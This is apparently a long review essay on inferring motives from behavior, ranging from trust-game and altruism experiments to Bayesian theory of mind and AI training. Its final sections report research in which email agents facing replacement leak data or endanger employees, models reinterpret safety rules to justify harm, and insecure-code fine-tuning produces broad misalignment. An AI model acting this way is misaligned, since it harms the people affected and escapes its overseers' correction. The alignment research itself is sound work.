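Each of the moral opportunists' choices looks principled. An observer who saw only the rounds with a multiplier of two would conclude that they care about equality, while one who saw only the rounds with a multiplier of six would conclude that they care about the investor's expectations. Their choices across all the rounds suggest that they follow whichever principle lets them keep more money.

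### One hundred situations and seven motives

Researchers can also let many motives operate at once and estimate how strong each one is. In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked what moves people to punish a wrongdoer or help a victim when they are unaffected by the wrong. In each round, a participant saw how one player, the transgressor, had divided 100 tokens with another, the victim, for example 88 to 12. The participant had 50 tokens and could either accept an offer, such as spending 10 to take 15 from the transgressor or spending 20 to give the victim 60, or do nothing.

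The researchers created 100 situations by combining five levels of inequality, five costs, two ratios of impact to cost, and two actions (punishing or helping). Each participant faced every situation three times. The researchers ran the experiment with 157 students in a laboratory in Beijing and then online with 1,258 students from more than 60 countries. The laboratory participants accepted 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish.

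Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be what the transgressor, the victim and the participant end up with. In the full model, the participant's utility is

U = x₃ − α·(amounts by which the others exceed x₃) − β·(amounts by which x₃ exceeds the others) − γ·δ·max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + ω·(x₁ + x₂) + κ·max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

The first term is self-interest. The seven remaining motives each have their own parameter.

| Parameter | Motive |
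|---|---|
| α | Dislike of having less than another player |
| β | Dislike of having more than another player |
| γ | Dislike of the transgressor having more than the victim |
| ω | Wish for the other two to have more in total |
| κ | Wish for the victim to end up ahead of the transgressor, or dislike of this if κ is negative |
| η_no | Tendency to discount the inequality when doing nothing, if intervening would be expensive |
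| η_yes | Tendency to discount the inequality that remains after an expensive intervention |

The last two parameters determine the factor δ = 2/(1 + exp(η·cost/50)), where η is η_no if the participant does nothing and η_yes if she intervenes. If η is 2, the victim's disadvantage counts for 80% of its full weight when intervening costs 10 tokens, and for 24% when it costs 50. The model treats participants as Boltzmann-rational.

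Opportunities to help the victim would not be enough to separate these motives. Suppose one participant has γ = 1 and another has ω = 1, with all their other parameters at zero. The split is 88 to 12 in the transgressor's favor, and each participant can spend 10 tokens to give the victim 15. Both gain 5 from doing so, the first because the gap shrinks by 15 and the second because the total grows by 15. They will respond alike to every offer of help that leaves the victim no better off than the transgressor. If they can instead spend 10 to take 15 from the transgressor, the first still gains 5, but the second loses 25 because the total falls by 15.

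### Whether a better fit shows that the motives are real

Wu and colleagues compared seven models. The first accepted offers at a fixed rate, the second contained only self-interest, and the others added the remaining motives step by step. A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so the researchers scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. With 300 choices per person, the full model beats the self-interest model on this score only if the person's choices are more than about 1,400 times as probable under the full model.

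The full model had the best score in both experiments. To check that the method wasn't biased toward complicated models, the researchers generated artificial choices from each simpler model and ran the comparison again. The comparison never picked the full model by mistake. Some parameters, such as β and γ, were strongly correlated among the participants, which could have meant that both measured the same motive. But when the researchers shuffled the parameters between people and simulated new choices, the parameters they recovered from those choices were almost uncorrelated. The correlation therefore seems to come from the participants rather than the model.

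These checks show that the simpler models miss something in the choices and that the experiment can distinguish the seven terms, but not that people have seven separate concerns. The comparison ranks only the models the researchers wrote down, and Wu and colleagues say only that people behave "as if" they were discounting inequality. The two discounting terms were partly a response to a pattern in the laboratory data, so their good fit there is weak evidence. The online experiment is better evidence because the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Even so, someone who takes pride in making sacrifices might behave much like someone with a high η_yes.

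Evidence from outside the task gives the model only modest support. Participants with a higher η_no scored as more selfish and less empathic on questionnaires, but the correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.25 in size after the researchers controlled for a related parameter. The model also reproduced the results of two earlier experiments on punishment, but only when the researchers assumed that victims, and witnesses to a theft, stop caring about the total, so this was not a pure prediction.

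The model also fitted 39% of the online participants less well than a simpler rule did. Of these 492 people, 191 responded only to the cost, 229 seemed to choose at random, and 72 always helped but never punished. They did worse on attention checks, and Wu and colleagues think they were not paying much attention. Inattention explains random choices well, but it is less convincing for the 72 who always helped, since someone who objects to punishment would make the same choices.

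### Avoiding harm or avoiding waste

In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025) used simpler choices to study differences between people. Two players earn points, and the first can then take a bonus that leaves the second with nothing. In one version, taking the bonus destroys the second player's points. In the other, a lottery has already destroyed them, and the first player can restore them by giving up the bonus. The payoffs are the same in both versions.

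If the second player has 4 points and the bonus is 5, someone who wants the largest total will take the bonus, but someone who wants to avoid harming others will not. If the second player has 8 points instead, neither will take it. By varying the points and the bonus, the researchers sorted people into four types. Some were selfish in every situation, some were selfish only when generosity meant giving up many points, some maximized the total, and some avoided harm.

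The series of experiments had 575 participants. In one experiment, 70 people made these choices for real money and acted generously 33% of the time. In another, 75 people rated destroying points as less socially appropriate than failing to restore them, although the people who made the choices destroyed points only slightly less often than they refused to restore them. The four types also responded differently when the researchers showed them groups that differed in how much they followed or approved of generous norms. Knowing someone's type therefore helped to predict responses beyond the choices that had revealed it.

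### Motives that experimenters miss or create

A separating test can distinguish only the motives that someone has thought of. Suppose the shopkeeper with the purse might also be honest out of habit, and that habit, like duty, makes him honest 95% of the time. If the probabilities start at 20% for duty, 20% for habit and 60% for prudence, one honest act changes them to 38%, 38% and 24%. An observer who forgot about habit would put duty at 61%. After many honest acts, that observer would be nearly certain of duty, although the correct probability would be about 50%.

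Batson and Shaw accept this limit. They say researchers must begin by listing the possible goals, and they hold their conclusion only until someone offers a plausible new egoistic explanation. Wu and colleagues excluded some motives on purpose. Their participants were anonymous and met each player only once, so they could gain nothing from a good reputation. The researchers acknowledge that reputation, deterrence and reciprocity matter in real life, and they leave adding them to the model for future work.

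Motives can also combine in one act. If the shopkeeper takes the right amount from the purse out of duty, we learn that duty is enough to keep him honest when his reputation is not at stake. At an ordinary sale, both duty and concern for his reputation may motivate him. Batson and Shaw allow that one person can have altruistic and egoistic motives at once, and that the strengths of these motives add up when both favor helping. Their experiments could therefore show that egoism isn't the whole explanation, but not that it plays no part.

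The test itself may change what people care about. Cao and colleagues' proof that two environments can reveal an agent's rewards assumes the rewards are the same in both. Batson tried to create the motive he wanted to study by asking participants to imagine a victim's feelings, so his results are evidence of what can motivate people but don't show how often it does.

Hiding the multiplier in the trust game might have had a similar effect. A guilt-averse trustee has to give up everything when the multiplier is two, which could push him into opportunism. Van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, tested this by having people play a second version with multipliers of four, six and eight. Of 94 participants, 74 stayed in the same category, and hardly any opportunists became guilt-averse. The researchers also reversed the game for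 a new group, so that the investor's expectations changed while the true multiplier stayed at four. This drew more attention to expectations, and guilt aversion became somewhat more common, but inequity aversion did not become rarer. The players' own accounts of their decisions mostly matched their categories. These motives therefore seem fairly stable, at least across versions of one game.

Participants may also suspect that they are being deceived and act differently as a result. Wu and colleagues told people that the unequal splits came from real players, when a computer had generated them. Afterward, 74 of the 1,258 online participants said they thought the experimenter had deceived them in some way. Their choices did not differ reliably from the others', which suggests that suspicion had little effect, though the others may have included people who were suspicious but didn't say so.

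Finally, researchers can't stage the situations where motives matter most. Batson and Shaw note that even a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades might be trying to escape guilt or win admiration. No experimenter could give him the same choice without the guilt. Experiments must use either small stakes or imaginary ones. The laboratory participants in Beijing risked at most 50 tokens a round, worth 1 yuan each, and Cialdini's students only said whether they would raise a dead friend's children.

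## Stated reasons, prior knowledge and brain measurements

When no experiment can separate two motives, an observer may still have evidence other than actions. The observer can ask people why they acted, use prior knowledge about people, or measure brain activity. Each kind of evidence requires an assumption about how it relates to motives, and that assumption can be wrong.

### The reasons people give

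In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people often explain their behavior without observing its causes. In one study, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

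In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The word pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, though most could still remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by using general theories about what makes people act. If so, these answers should be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. People can also be wrong about why they acted in moral situations. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present, but their participants insisted that the other witnesses hadn't influenced them.

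Nisbett and Wilson themselves point out some weaknesses in these studies. The passersby may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the researchers chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Adair and Spinner add in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

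*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Similarly, the position of the stockings was a cause of the choice but not a motive for it, since nobody wants stockings because they are on the right. A passerby who chose a pair could know that she was looking for good quality without knowing why that pair seemed best.

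### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

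Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time. Counting those who said afterward that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had picked a blond woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so some of the original reasons remained. Researchers later tried the same trick with foods and scents, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

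The experimenters deceived these people about what they had chosen, which rarely happens in ordinary life, so the result doesn't show that people invent reasons when nobody has misled them. But Johansson and colleagues also found that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices were equally confident, detailed and emotional. An interviewer can't assume, then, that a confident, detailed explanation is true.

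### Reasons that make people look good

People may also know their motives and misreport them. Weiß and colleagues warn that social desirability, the wish to give answers others will approve of, tends to bias reported motives. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that a shopkeeper is honest out of duty and a 75% chance that he is protecting his reputation. When asked, a dutiful man says "duty" 95% of the time, and a man protecting his reputation says it 80% of the time because it sounds better. The answer "duty" then raises the probability of duty only to 28%. If the man instead says that honesty is good for business, the probability falls to 8%. The unflattering answer changes the estimate more because fewer people have a reason to fake it.

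An anonymous survey can help because people have less to gain from a false answer. If only 30% of the men protecting their reputation claimed to act from duty in such a survey, that answer would raise the probability of duty to 51%. People sometimes report motives that aren't especially noble. Weiß and colleagues describe a study of donations after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which people at first most often said they were motivated by their own distress. A year later, the most common motive reported was the wish to relieve the suffering of others.

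### When people know how they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to the pessimists. In three of its studies, participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between movies. The options varied on nine features, which for homes included size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

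The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Without the participants who had an easy task because they had considered only one feature, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for the homes. Participants were less accurate about whether they had used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance.

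*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people can report accurately on how they think by observing themselves, without introspection. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal to an outsider.

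These results suggest that self-reports can be good enough to predict behavior, because the estimated weights describe how someone chooses. But Morris and colleagues compared the reports with participants' earlier choices, not later ones. They also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, and participants had little reason to lie about liking large kitchens. Even an accurate weight leaves the motive unknown, since someone who cares a lot about the kitchen may love cooking or want to impress guests.

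### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer who can't ask about someone's reasons, or doesn't trust the answer, can use what they already know about people. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) treats understanding an action as running a model of a rational agent in reverse, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extends this approach to infer beliefs and desires together. The calculation has four steps.

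1. List the possible combinations of beliefs and desires.
2. Give each combination a prior probability, using whatever is known about the person.
3. Work out how likely the observed action would be under each combination, assuming that people usually choose sensible ways to get what they want.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each combination, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Suppose he misreads labels 5% of the time, and that he takes a can 90% of the time if he thinks it contains what he wants and 1% of the time otherwise. The last two columns show what observers with two different priors should conclude after seeing him take the can.

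| What he wants | What he thinks is in the can | Chance that he takes it | Conclusion if he is equally likely to want either fish | Conclusion if there is only a 2% chance that he wants anchovies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 90% | 94% | 24% |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tuna | Anchovies | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Tuna | Tuna | 90% | 5% | 63% |

An observer who knows nothing about the man's tastes should conclude that he wants anchovies. But an observer who knows he has always hated them should suspect that he misread the label, and might want to tell him.

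The method can reveal a desire for something that isn't available. In a well-known example, a student is looking for lunch from food trucks that sell Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food. There are only two parking spaces, one of them hidden behind a building. She walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to buy Korean food. If she liked Korean food best, she would have stopped at the first truck, and if she liked Lebanese food best, she would have bought it. She probably likes Mexican food best and hoped to find that truck around the corner.

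*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to infer what a person can see, as well as their beliefs and desires, from their movement. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* (Richardson, Baker and colleagues) reports that a Bayesian model explains well how adults infer beliefs and desires from someone's path. This is evidence about how people interpret one another, but it doesn't show how often their interpretations are correct.

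A wrong assumption about what someone knows can lead the method to a wrong conclusion with high confidence. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but doesn't realize that she could reach the bakery by walking through an unlocked building. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes that she knows all the routes will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

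The researchers simulated this situation with mazes. The simulated walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because it didn't know about the shortcuts in the other two. A program that assumed full knowledge inferred that the walker preferred the other goal. A program that allowed for the walker not knowing about the shortcuts identified the preferred goal correctly. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgments were closer to those of the second program.

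### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never have occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that a cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron doesn't want one either, though he has never met the cousin. He can infer this because the cousin presumably values health, which a scorpion would threaten.

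De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems should make the same kind of inference, from one value to another as well as from actions to values. The total value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers every other outcome x that o might affect. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't occur. The probabilities are those the person believes. They must also describe what o would cause rather than what it is a sign of. Carrying tissues may be a sign of a cold, but it doesn't cause one.

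Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes her risk is 4% with a flu shot and 10% without. The shot's impact is the difference between the two expected values, −4 − (−10) = 6. If she values the sore arm at −1, the shot is worth 5 to her and she gets it. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the shot will be worth −1 and she will skip it. A learner that had observed her getting shots every year and inferred that she enjoys them would wrongly predict that she will get this one too.

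This approach could help most with events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe, because there are no past choices to learn from. But de Font-Reaulx offers only an argument and a formula, without testing a working system. The formula also doesn't remove the original ambiguity. A value of 5 for the shot could come from fear of the flu, from wanting to protect a grandmother, or from liking shots for their own sake. We reject the last explanation because of another prior, our knowledge that hardly anyone likes shots.

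### How much to trust a prior

When two motives make all the evidence equally likely, an observer's conclusion about which one produced the behavior is only as well justified as the observer's prior. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers need assumptions about people, but we can't infer which assumptions are correct from the fact that some are needed.

A prior can have good support. Among the vegetarians in Rothgerber's survey, 57% gave mainly ethical reasons, so 57% is a reasonable starting point for another vegetarian who reads the same newsletters. It would be a poor starting point for patients whose doctors told them to give up meat. Observers can also check their priors against later evidence, and without such checks they may repeat the same error for years. If someone gives each of 100 shopkeepers a 70% chance of being dutiful, about 70 of them should turn out to be dutiful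 when a separating test becomes possible.

### The whistleblower's motives

Different observers can bring different expectations to the same action. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compare how people and AI models judge a whistleblower's motives. In the story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that were never provided. The doctor either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The judges rate 12 statements about his reasons, three for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

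The human ratings came from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Shi compared them with ratings from ten models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B and four of Anthropic's Claude models. When the doctor reported the fraud, all ten models rated him higher than people did on concern for others, and lower on self-interest and eagerness to harm. Gemma's ratings of his concern for others were 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people's on a six-point scale. Most models also rated him higher on duty, especially when he went to the newspaper. But Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on all four motives.

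People and models also differed when they could answer freely. In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. But Gemma could attribute such a motive when the story gave a reason for it. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned one.

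A difference like this could affect real judgments. Suppose one judge starts with a 10% probability that a whistleblower is malicious, and another with 1%. Both then see an angry email that is five times as likely if he is malicious as if he is not. The first judge's probability rises to 36% and the second's to only 5%.

Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma's ratings matched its internal representations. They wrote 70 everyday stories, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They used these stories to train linear probes, simple formulas that use the network's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represents a motive. They put each probe's reading and the model's rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for stories that state the motive and 0 the level for stories that state an opposite one. The table gives the results for a doctor who goes to the authorities.

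| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of duty and concern for others were clearly higher than the internal readings, while the differences for the other two motives were within the margin of error. Wu and Shi conclude that the model overstates good motives in its answers but doesn't hide bad motives, because it hardly represents the bad ones.

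The conclusion about hidden motives is more convincing for the wish to harm than for self-interest. When the researchers added the grudge, both the internal reading and the rating for the wish to harm rose by about 0.2. When they made the doctor a rival for his colleague's position, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may miss self-interest that a story implies but does not state. The probes also come from only one model, and they can detect only information that the network stores in a simple form.

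The whistleblower is fictional and the story doesn't give his motive, so the ratings mainly reflect what each judge expects of whistleblowers, not whether people or models are right about him. A model that agreed perfectly with people would share their expectations, including any mistaken ones. To find out whose expectations are more accurate, researchers would need to study real whistleblowers whose motives they had established in some other way.

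### Two motives in a brain scanner

Brain measurements could in principle reveal a motive that someone can't or won't report. Weiß and colleagues review attempts to do this, including one by Grit Hein, a member of their group. In that experiment, published in *Science* in 2016, Hein and four colleagues tried to tell whether people were generous out of empathy or out of reciprocity, the wish to return a kindness.

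To create the motives, the researchers randomly assigned 34 participants to an empathy group or a reciprocity group. The 18 people in the empathy group watched a partner receive painful shocks. The 16 in the reciprocity group had a partner who gave up money to spare them from shocks. The partners were secretly working for the experimenters. Each participant then lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose whether to give up money so that the partner would receive more. They also made these choices for a second person who had done nothing to create either motive.

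Both groups were more generous to the partner than to the second person, and by about the same amount, so their behavior didn't show which group they were in. The researchers then measured activity in three brain regions and estimated how strongly each region influenced the others. They trained a computer program to distinguish the two groups from these measurements, and it classified each participant using only what it had learned from other people.

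| What the program used | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Increase in generous choices | 41% |
| Amount of activity in the three regions | 55% |
| Connections between the regions, and inputs to them | 68% |
| The three most useful connections | 77% |

Only the last two results were reliably better than guessing. The 77% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the number of connections that gave the highest accuracy. Even the 68% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, because the sample was small. If the program is right 68% of the time about each group, a result of "empathy" raises the probability of that motive from 50% to 68%, or from 25% to about 42%. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a good separating test.

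The program's labels also came from the experimenters. It learned to distinguish people who had watched a partner suffer from people who had received a favor, and the researchers assumed that these experiences had produced the intended motives. This assumption has some support, since people who felt worse while watching their partner's pain were later more generous. But someone in the empathy group could still have given money out of duty, and the program would have counted "empathy" as the correct answer. It could report only the two motives it had learned.

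The program may also have detected something that accompanies a motive rather than the motive itself. In the reciprocity group, one of the most useful connections was stronger in people who liked their partner more. If the program was partly detecting affection, it might misclassify empathic help for an old friend as returning a favor. Weiß and colleagues consider the evidence for separate brain networks behind egoistic and empathic helping inconclusive, because most studies have compared motives across different tasks, and the tasks may explain the differences.

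Interpreting a brain scan can also require already knowing the motive it was meant to reveal. Weiß and colleagues describe a study in which a region involved in processing rewards responded similarly when participants received money and when a charity did. Some researchers call giving egoistic when people do it for the pleasure it brings. But a donor may enjoy giving because she cares about the people she helps, in which case the pleasure results from her concern and is not her reason for giving. Activity in the reward region would look the same in either case.

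Researchers could get better labels from behavior. The trust game with a hidden multiplier, for example, sorted players by their choices across many rounds. A program trained on those groups would learn from motives that the players' choices had already told apart. It might then help identify motives in situations where no such test is possible, if the same motive looks the same in the brain there.

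## Training AI on behavior: the same examples can teach different values

Developers of AI systems face the same ambiguity when they use examples to teach a system values. They collect behavior that expresses the values they want and train the system on it. If several motives would produce that behavior, the examples don't determine which one the system acquires.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give it prompts x with good answers y and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce

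L = −Σ log P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the examples. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods grade only what the network does during training. Suppose a shop's AI assistant learns from ten thousand honest sales to regular customers. A network that would cheat a stranger and one that wouldn't can assign the same probabilities to all of those sales, so L is the same for both.

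The starting weights and the patterns a network learns most easily partly determine which of these networks results from training. These factors act like an observer's prior, except that usually nobody chose them with the ambiguity in mind.

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. The agent made this error less often when they had placed the coin at random in some training levels.

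### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to set the prior deliberately. Their training examples were conversations in which an AI assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it favors affordable things, favors American things, or likes certain cheeses.

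The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model not yet trained to act as an assistant. Each copy went through three stages.

1. It trained on documents, written for the experiment, that discuss how the assistant should behave and why. One copy's documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. Li and colleagues call this stage model spec midtraining, because a "model spec" is a developer's description of how its AI should behave.
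2. It learned to follow instructions from general examples.
3. It trained on the cheese conversations, which were identical for both copies.

The researchers then asked the copies about subjects the cheese conversations didn't cover. The first copy consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic policy and culture.

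The documents might have produced these values without the cheese conversations. To check, Li and colleagues trained other copies on only the documents and the general examples. These copies expressed the intended values less than the copies that went through all three stages. This comparison isn't quite enough, because the cheese conversations might make any model favor affordable or American things a little more, whatever it had been trained on before.

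Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a stricter test on six language models. If T measures how far a model's answers express a value, they calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are pro-American with neither training, 50% with only the document training, 35% with only the cheese training, and 70% with both. The result is 70 − 35 − 50 + 30 = 15 percentage points, so the documents had a larger effect on a model that also had the cheese training. If the model with both had scored 55%, the result would be zero, meaning the two effects just added up.

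| Language model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly above zero, Gemma's 0.04 is borderline, and the other five could be chance. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the copies trained on the pro-American documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. The documents alone therefore seem to explain much of the change in values, and they only sometimes change what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so the individual figures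 are rough.

### An email agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem, which they call agentic misalignment. In these tests, a language model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

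The documents for this experiment explained why an AI system shouldn't put its own survival first, for example because fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without emails or tools, so they were very different from the tests. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of the model without the documents, using examples that included the reasoning before each answer.

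The table shows how often each model took a harmful action. Baines and colleagues retested the published models, and their figures are in parentheses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

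The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, and in the second set of measurements the documents reduced harmful actions only from 14% to 11%. Li and colleagues report that, for both models, training on the documents and then fine-tuning without reasoning worked better than fine-tuning with reasoning but without the documents.

More examples can partly replace the documents. In tests with 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well without the documents as with them. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3 needed about 10 times as many, and with the largest numbers of examples it took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. Enough examples with reasoning can replace the documents, perhaps because each one gives a motive as well as an answer.

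Li and colleagues then compared documents based on five rules alone with documents that added either the reasons for the rules or more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule may be less likely to find a loophole in it.

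### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues also invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions cost and gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers trained copies of a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about clerks with one aim or the other. They then fine-tuned all the copies on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

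In new cases where the two aims conflicted, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheese, copies that had read different documents behaved differently after training on the same examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that put profit above the charter, the first copy followed the charter 13% of the time. When the replacements instead put the charter above profit, the second copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

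Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is fragile, since 2% of the examples undid the effect of documents thousands of times as long. The result makes more sense if we treat the examples as evidence. Like the thousand honest sales, the other 8,028 assignments fit both aims equally well. Only the 164 replacements could distinguish the aims, and all of them favored profit. Someone who had read all about the charter and then watched a clerk ignore it 164 times out of 164 would also conclude that the clerk cared about money.

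This remains a practical concern because real training data contain mistakes, and those mistakes may be the only examples that distinguish two motives. When Baines and colleagues added harmful answers to 2% of the email agent's fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and reached 65% without them.

The training method can matter as much as the examples. In a test with another language model and the original ambiguous assignments, the charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the model reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.

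Two AI companies have tried similar training on models closer to their products. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training models on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. After the models also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, most of the difference between those trained on documents about good behavior and those trained on documents about bad behavior disappeared. The difference also didn't carry over to realistic conversations or tasks. The documents were mainly stories about fictional AI systems, so the result may not apply to documents that explain a model's own behavior.

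McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, report a more encouraging result from Google DeepMind. They tried to instill a list of good traits in Gemini 3 Flash by training it on documents that describe Gemini as having the traits and conversations that demonstrate them. Four tests put the model in situations unlike its training, such as talking with someone whose delusions grow worse. The conversations improved its behavior on all four tests. The documents improved it on most of them, and often added to the effect of the conversations. But the documents were hard to get right, and the first models trained on them could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them.

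One of their failures shows that good examples can teach the wrong lesson. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote conversations in which it did. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?". Every example fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". Including a few clear questions with direct answers would have distinguished the two rules.

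### Insecure code for a class

The apparent reason for an answer can also change what a model learns from it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

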